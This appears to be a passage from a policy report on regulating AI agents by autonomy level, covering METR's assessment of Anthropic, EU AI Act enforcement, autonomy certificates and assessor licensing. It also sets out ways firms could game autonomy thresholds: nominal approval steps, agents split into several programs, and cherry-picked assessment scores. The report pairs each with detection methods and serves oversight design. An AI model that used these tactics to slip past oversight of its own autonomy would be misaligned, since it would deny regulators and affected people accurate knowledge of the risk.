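METR also made its own assessment, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

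METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. If a legal duty had begun at a factor of two, METR's eleven weeks of unusually good access would not have been enough to determine whether the duty applied.

The public could check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment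 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those earlier terms, with only the company's internal report as evidence, although Anthropic made no redactions.

METR's access also had limits beyond those set by redaction rights. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to run the unreleased models, so it reviewed Anthropic's measurements without repeating them. An assessor who reviewed the payment agent this way would read the vendor's test results but would not test the agent by sending it invoices.

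Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR met the financial condition by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator that could lose access for criticising a company faces a similar pressure to a Gujarat auditor who could lose a fee for reporting a violation.

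A statute could reduce this dependence by giving the assessor a right to the evidence and letting the regulator read an unredacted report. The public would get a shorter report. For the payment agent, the public report might give the autonomy level, the date and the version tested. The regulator would also see the bank limits and the logs.

### What a regulator can examine

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't have to rely on a provider's goodwill. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

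These powers fit the payment agent poorly, because most of what makes it autonomous lies outside the model. If one company provides both a model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office can also supervise the system. Otherwise, national authorities usually do. The firm's agent combines one company's model with another's scaffold, so a full investigation could need both the Commission and a national authority, if either had grounds to open one.

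A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to examine one main question about one company. Examining all 30 products in the AI Agent Index at that rate would occupy about 18 people for a year. An inspector can check an approval setting in minutes, so the same staff could cover thousands of deployments if the duty depended on settings.

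The city found one problem where the Comptroller found 17, which suggests that skill matters as well as numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) similarly reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A regulator also has a mild incentive to find nothing, because every violation it finds creates work. New Yorkers learned how much the city had missed only because another public body audited it.

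### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for AI agents. To get one, a developer would give the issuing body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a written argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. It is modelled on the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. The body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Renewing a certificate after a minor change could be quicker.

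Private tests help because a developer can't tune its agent to invoices it hasn't seen. But they can't prove that an agent never exceeds a level. Suppose the payment agent decides when to ask for a signature, and it asks in all 200 test transfers. If the tests are independent and resemble real work, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it skips the signature less than about 1.5% of the time. For a firm that makes 10,000 payments a year, that could still mean up to about 150 unapproved payments. But if the bank refuses any transfer without a signature, the assessor can confirm the limit by checking the bank's settings and trying one unsigned payment. An autonomy case is therefore much stronger when something outside the model enforces the limit.

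The certificate would be stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. A bank could use it to reject instructions from any agent certified above L4. The bank would then be helping with enforcement, and banks already have reason to avoid disputed payments. The certificate would have to be hard to copy, and the bank would need a way to confirm that the firm hadn't changed the agent since the tests.

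Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, or companies could issue certificates. They don't specify who would choose or pay the issuer. If developers could choose among competing companies, the company with the easiest tests would probably get the most business.

### Whether assessors should need a licence

Two California bills took different approaches to outside assessment. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but it didn't create a licence for auditors. SB 813, which legislators took up in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. An early version would also have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

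A regulator that licenses assessors can revoke the licence of one who approves everything. This is especially important if a certificate protects its holder in court, because a careless assessor could then leave an injured person without compensation. Licensing would also stop a vendor from hiring a friendly consultant with no experience of agents and calling the assessment independent.

The objection to licensing assessors is that nobody yet knows what a competent assessor of agenticness has to do. The available rubrics produce moderate agreement between raters, and the behavioural tests haven't been compared with one another. A licensing exam written now could entrench a poor method, and a large accounting firm would handle the paperwork more easily than a small research group. A licence also does little to make assessors independent if the client still chooses and pays them. Gujarat's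 auditors needed the state's approval to work, but many still reported what their clients wanted under the old system, in which the clients chose and paid them.

Licensing assessors on the basis of their accuracy would answer part of this objection. The reference configurations used to calibrate assessors could also serve as the licensing exam, and applicants whose scores were erratic or consistently too low would fail. The regulator could later change the method without having to create a new profession. Where a duty depends only on facts, such as whether a transfer needs a signature, the person who checks them probably does not need a licence.

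### Dividing the work

Having an independent assessor test every product would be the most thorough arrangement, but slow and expensive. Leaving all the measurement to providers would be cheap, but would give them the freedom that employers had in New York. A compromise is for the provider to measure every product, an independent assessor to repeat a random sample of those measurements, and the regulator to audit the assessor.

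Suppose a vendor could save €100,000 by understating an agent's autonomy, and assessors repeated one assessment in ten. Even if they caught every false score they rechecked, the fine would have to exceed €1 million for understatement to lose the vendor money on average. If they caught only half, it would have to exceed €2 million. The assessor or the regulator must also choose which products to recheck, because a vendor would offer the ones likely to look best.

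Repeating a test to check a score gives weaker evidence than rechecking a fact, because scores vary by chance. If the vendor's and assessor's scores each have a standard error of 5 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 (the square root of 5² + 5²). The vendor's score would have to be about 12 points lower than the assessor's for the regulator to be 95% confident that the gap wasn't due to chance. If the vendor reported 58 and the assessor then measured 63, the difference wouldn't justify a fine.

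Averages over many systems are more informative. If the regulator re-scored 30 of an assessor's clients with the same precision, the average difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. An assessor whose scores were 5 points too low on average would be easy to detect, even if no single score were provably wrong. The regulator could then retrain the assessor or withdraw its licence. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the regulator's own team isn't too strict.

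For the payment agent, the parties could divide the work like this:

| What needs measuring | Who measures it | Who repeats a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, transfer limits and approval rules | The firm, with written confirmation from the bank | An inspector, using the live settings |
| How quickly clerks approve payments, and how often they refuse | The firm, from its logs | An inspector, who picks the dates |
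| Behaviour when an instruction is vague or a payment fails | The vendor, at the default and most autonomous settings | An assessor whom the regulator chooses |
| Whether assessors score consistently | The regulator, with reference configurations | A public auditor |

A small firm could manage its share of the measurement, because it would mostly be reading its own settings. The vendor would pay for the expensive tests once and spread the cost over all its customers. But those tests wouldn't cover an unusual prompt or a tool the firm had added, so a firm that used either would have to run a short test itself or ask the vendor to run one.

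A vendor can leave a damaging log out of an evidence file, so in at least some repeat measurements the assessor should log in to the running agent, export the tool list and approval records directly, and ask the bank for its own copy of the limits.

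## Deployments structured to fall below a threshold

A firm can arrange a deployment to score low even when the assessor has accurate logs and bank limits. Suppose a law requires trained supervisors for every agent at L5. The firm could hire the supervisors, or it could change its payment agent until an assessor rates it L4. Some changes make the agent safer, which is what a threshold is meant to encourage, but others lower the rating without reducing the number of wrong payments.

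The firm's motive is a poor guide to whether a change reduces risk. If the firm cuts the agent's bank limit from €50,000 a day to €900 purely to escape a duty, forged invoices can cost it no more than €900 a day, and the law has worked. If it adds an approval button that a clerk clicks without looking, it may be acting in good faith, but forged invoices still get paid. A regulator should therefore compare how many wrong actions take effect, and how much damage each can do, before and after the change.

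Firms respond to thresholds. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. They estimate that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller drop at 50 when they counted staff from payroll declarations, so some firms may have avoided the laws by underreporting their staff rather than by staying small.

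A regulator could look for the same pattern in the agenticness scores that vendors report. If the threshold were 60, a cluster of scores at 58 and 59 would suggest that some vendors were designing systems to stay below the threshold or misreporting their scores, but it wouldn't show which vendors. Re-scoring a sample of the systems would help to distinguish misreporting from deliberate design, as re-measurement did for Gujarat's pollution audits.

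Vendors could also exploit measurement error by commissioning several assessments and filing the lowest score. With the earlier standard error of 5, an agent with a true score of 63 has about a 27% chance of scoring below 60 on a single assessment, and about a 62% chance of doing so at least once in three independent assessments. A register of every assessment a vendor commissions, including abandoned ones, would expose this practice.

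### Approval steps that nobody uses in earnest

Adding an approval step is probably the easiest way to lower an autonomy level. It moves the payment agent from L5 to L4 and changes the approval column of its permission inventory, even if nobody looks at the invoices. Measurements that rely on settings or code therefore can't distinguish real review from approval without review. Approval times can reveal the worst cases, in which invoices are approved too quickly for anyone to have read them.

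The clerk's approval rate is much less informative. Suppose the agent prepares 10,000 payments a year, 200 of them wrong, and the clerk never rejects a correct one.

| Share of errors the clerk catches | Payments approved | Wrong payments that go out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.2% | 20 |
| 50% | 99.0% | 100 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 190 |

A careful clerk and a careless one both approve nearly every payment, because nearly every payment is correct. The value of the approval step depends on how often the clerk catches the wrong ones, which the firm can't tell from its logs unless it later finds out which payments were wrong.

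Experiments suggest that people often miss errors in suggestions made by software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group graded 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

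Reviewers did better in a Pennsylvania county where call workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made their risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the families, which probably helped. By the same reasoning, a clerk who sees only a payee and an amount has little chance of catching a forged invoice, but would have a fair chance if they also saw the purchase order and the supplier's usual account number.

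Neither study involved payments, so an assessor would have to measure the clerk's catch rate by planting false invoices among the real ones and blocking any resulting transfers at the bank. If the clerk caught all 60 planted errors, the assessor could be 95% confident that the clerk misses less than about 5% of errors like those. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the clerk shouldn't know which week the test takes place.

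### What the Commission's draft says about human involvement

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification under the AI Act on 19 May 2026. In the draft, whether a system qualifies as high-risk under the Act's list of uses depends only on whether its intended purpose includes one of them. Adding a person doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't change the system's status. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use that oversight as a reason to avoid the requirements.

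Human involvement can still matter to the Article 6(3) exemption, but only as evidence about the system's task. For example, it might help show that a tool only prepares material for a recruiter's assessment. The draft states that a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. If a tool produces a specific recommendation about an applicant, its task isn't preparatory, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

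A law triggered by autonomy couldn't copy this rule. The Commission can disregard approval steps because its test depends on purpose, but an autonomy scale partly measures whether someone approves an action. Such a law would need to define real approval. The draft comes closest to doing so when it discusses tools that flag unusual past decisions, where human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and take account of what the original decision-maker considered. It sets no minimum review time or share of errors that reviewers must catch. Technical standards might eventually provide more detail, but according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

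The European Commission doesn't appear to have adopted the final guidelines yet. Consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covers other Commission work on high-risk systems but doesn't mention adoption. The guidelines won't bind courts even once they are final.

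### SCHUFA and the word "solely"

Data protection law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An obvious way around the article is to have a person issue the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the details and weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the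 decisions about contracts.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has the required effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for its effect, the German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan if the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself an automated decision, even though someone else formally grants or refuses the loan.

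The Court adopted this reading partly to stop companies from avoiding Article 22. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA. OQ then couldn't get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the Court's reading, such scoring is prohibited unless a contract requires it, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

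The ruling's test is how strongly people rely on an automated output. This is the right evidence for showing that an approval step is nominal, but it leaves much uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The Court didn't specify what share of refusals would be enough, so a score that led to refusal 70% of the time might or might not qualify. A credit agency's duties can also depend on its customers' conduct, which it may not be able to observe. A vendor of a hiring agent would face the same problem if some recruiters read every application and others always accepted the agent's shortlist.

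A bank's staff may often agree with a score because they studied each file and reached the same conclusion themselves, in which case the score might have little influence on their decisions. An assessor could test this by showing staff a sample of files with the scores removed or altered and checking whether their decisions changed.

### One agent divided into several

The firm could also replace its payment agent with three smaller programs:

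| Program | What it does | Does it plan? | Does it act outside the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Copies the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice | No | No |
| Scheduler | Decides which invoices to pay tonight | Yes | No |
| Payer | Sends every payment on the scheduler's list | No | Yes |

If a duty applied only to agents that both plan and act directly on the world, none of the three programs would qualify, although together they do what the payment agent did. Splitting an agent in this way defeats any score, rubric or inventory that is applied to one program at a time. A rule about irreversible payments without approval would still cover the program that pays. But if the rule applied only to agents that can send more than €1,000 a day, the firm could run ten such programs with a limit of €900 each and send up to €9,000 a day.

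An assessor can detect the split by sending a test invoice to the inbox and following it to the bank. Shared credentials, a common trigger, or a list that one program writes and another acts on would also show that the programs form one system. For the ten payment programs, the assessor should add up the limits on every program that draws on the same account.

Splitting a system can be good security rather than avoidance. The program that reads messages from strangers has no access to the bank. If the program that makes payments compared each account number with a supplier list that neither of the other programs could edit, an email with false bank details would no longer divert a payment. The assessor could check this by sending such an email through the whole arrangement. If the split stops the false payment, it has reduced the risk, even if the firm introduced it to lower a score.

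The European Commission takes the whole-system approach in its draft. It classifies several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor of hiring software therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one module extract qualifications, another compare them with the job description and a third choose whom to reject. This approach doesn't cover the payment agent, since paying suppliers isn't a listed use.

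The draft exempts procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and don't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that removes duplicate applications could therefore remain exempt. But a later paragraph withholds the exemption from any system that forms part of either a high-risk decision process or complex interconnected systems, such as agentic ones. Under a literal reading, the duplicate remover could lose its exemption merely because an agent calls it. The paragraph also refers back to the wrong passage, one about natural persons, so the broad wording may be a drafting error. The final guidelines should settle which reading is right, since modular products are common and most are not attempts at avoidance.

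The Commission also anticipates deployments split between organisations. Several listed uses cover systems that private companies operate on behalf of public authorities, so an authority can't avoid the rules by outsourcing the work. This coverage doesn't extend to companies acting on their own behalf. The draft gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its own legal duty to detect money laundering, and so isn't acting for the police.

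### Autonomy as a customer's choice

A vendor can ship a payment agent that requires approval by default but lets customers switch to automatic payment with one click. A score based on the default settings misses the automatic option. Scoring the most autonomous setting as well captures that option but doesn't show how many customers use it.

The vendor's records could show that. An assessor would ask what share of customers turn approvals off, how soon, and whether the setup guide or sales demonstration tells them to. The cautious default protects most of the people it was meant for if 95% of customers keep the approvals, but if most turn them off in the first month, the default score applies to a product that few people use. Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more than less experienced users do, which is a reason not to assume that most customers keep the default.

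Some customers may keep the approval step switched on but install another program to give the approvals. The settings and the vendor's records would then show an L4 deployment, although the agent was working at L5. Approvals that arrive within a fraction of a second, or at three in the morning, would reveal this.

EU law only partly addresses how duties shift when a customer changes a product. The European Commission explains in the draft that a deployer can take on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. This would apply to a firm that started using a general office agent to rank job applicants, but not to one that switched off approvals for supplier payments, because the purpose would stay the same.

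If a law instead based the vendor's duties on every mode it offers and the firm's duties on the mode it uses, as suggested earlier, the vendor could reduce its duties by removing the risky mode but not by shipping it switched off. Some uncertainty would remain about modes that customers build with the vendor's programming tools.

### "Assistant" labels and excluded uses

Labels and contract terms are even easier to change than settings. A vendor might call its payment agent an "assistant" in its legal filings, or sell a general office agent under terms that forbid using it for hiring. Either tactic would defeat a classification based on the vendor's own description. To detect them, an assessor would compare the filings and terms with the vendor's advertising, templates, demonstrations and customer support. A template called "Rank my applicants" would be stronger evidence than a clause forbidding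 use in hiring.

Under the Commission's draft, an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough on its own, and providers must describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all their materials. An exclusion can still reduce risk if the provider enforces it, for instance by blocking uploads of job applications and closing the accounts of customers who evade the block. The draft focuses on what providers write and promote, so it is less clear how much enforcement would count in a provider's favor, or what would happen if a provider stated its limits consistently but knew that many customers ignored them.

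In driving automation, for example, legal duties can depend on a level that the manufacturer assigns according to how it designed the system to be used. The engineering body SAE defines the usual levels. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. California treats a vehicle as autonomous only at Level 3 or above.

Tesla classifies its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system as Level 2. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that the company runs its California ride-hailing service under the same kind of permit as a limousine operator. Tesla hadn't applied for an autonomous-vehicle permit, and it didn't have to do the safety reporting required of its competitors Waymo and Zoox.

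Tesla described the technology differently to regulators and customers. In December 2020, according to Electrek, a company lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Tesla expected its City Streets feature to remain largely unchanged in the full release. Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never Be Full Self-Driving* quotes the same correspondence, which placed the feature firmly at Level 2. But from May 2021, Tesla advertised on its website a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

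The DMV brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 for misleading advertising. Tesla argued that the department had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for years. An administrative judge rejected that argument. According to Electrek (2026), the judge said Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days.

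On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturer's suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, so neither suspension would take effect (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company dropped that name in Europe in October 2026, after German objections, but kept it in the United States.

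These rulings concerned the names and did not change the Level 2 classification. The DMV's case supported that classification, because the department maintained that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla therefore had to change its advertising but kept the lighter duties. That is reasonable if drivers do supervise their cars, but a Level 2 classification reflects what the manufacturer requires of drivers, who may not comply. A vendor that declared its payment agent L4 because the manual requires clerks to read each invoice would likewise be assuming that the clerks comply.

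A law on agents could judge a product by the most autonomous description its vendor gives to anyone. This would be easy to enforce, because a regulator would only have to read the advertisements. The vendor of a weak product with exaggerated advertising could also face duties under the law, but could avoid them by correcting the advertisements, which would benefit customers too.

### Choosing remedies

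Assessing the whole system is the most direct answer to splitting, but the law has to define where a system ends. The payment agent depends on a bank, a model developer and perhaps a supplier's own agent, and if all of them counted as one system, nobody would be clearly responsible. A workable boundary might include every component that the deployer controls and that helps carry out the same task. Companies would still argue about whether to include shared services, such as a database that twenty agents use.

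The best way to address nominal approval is to plant errors and measure how many the clerk catches. Requiring a minimum override rate would be less useful, because a clerk could reach 2% by rejecting one payment in fifty at random. A catch rate is harder to fake, but the firm can't know it before the agent starts work, and it may fall when an experienced clerk leaves. The law could reduce this uncertainty by setting the number of planted errors and the pass mark, and by letting a new deployment count as L4 for its first three months if the clerk sees the relevant documents.

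Anti-avoidance clauses let an authority disregard an arrangement that exists mainly to escape a duty. They can cover tricks that nobody foresaw when writing the law, but they are the least predictable remedy. The AI Act penalizes providers that misclassify a system to circumvent the high-risk rules, but that purpose is hard to prove when splitting a deployment or adding an approval step also has a legitimate engineering reason. Under a clause based on effects, the regulator would instead assess whether the arrangement lets through as many harmful actions as before. Firms might still not know in advance what the regulator would decide, so it could offer advance rulings on proposed arrangements.

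Graduated duties reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold. If all duties began at a score of 60 and together cost €40,000 a year, a vendor could save that much by scoring 59. If the same duties began in four steps of €10,000, scoring just below any one threshold would save only €10,000. But with closely spaced thresholds, measurement error would more often change which duties apply. Graduated duties also would not stop a vendor from understating its score by a wide margin.

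All of these remedies require someone to check what companies declare. Uuk reports that an open letter to EU leaders made this point about the most advanced models, whose most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. Customers may do some of the checking. Osborne Clarke expects them to refuse AI systems if they disagree with the provider's high-risk classification, because a mistake could affect them too. Customer checks are less likely to help when the customer also benefits from the low score, as the firm would if it wanted to avoid paying for supervisors.

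For the payment agent, a regulator could start by following one invoice through the whole arrangement and planting errors for the clerk to find, which are the two cheapest tests. If the clerk missed most of the errors, the assessor would score the deployment as L5 regardless of its settings. The firm could then hire supervisors, give the clerk more time and better documents, or lower the bank limit until a missed error could do little damage.
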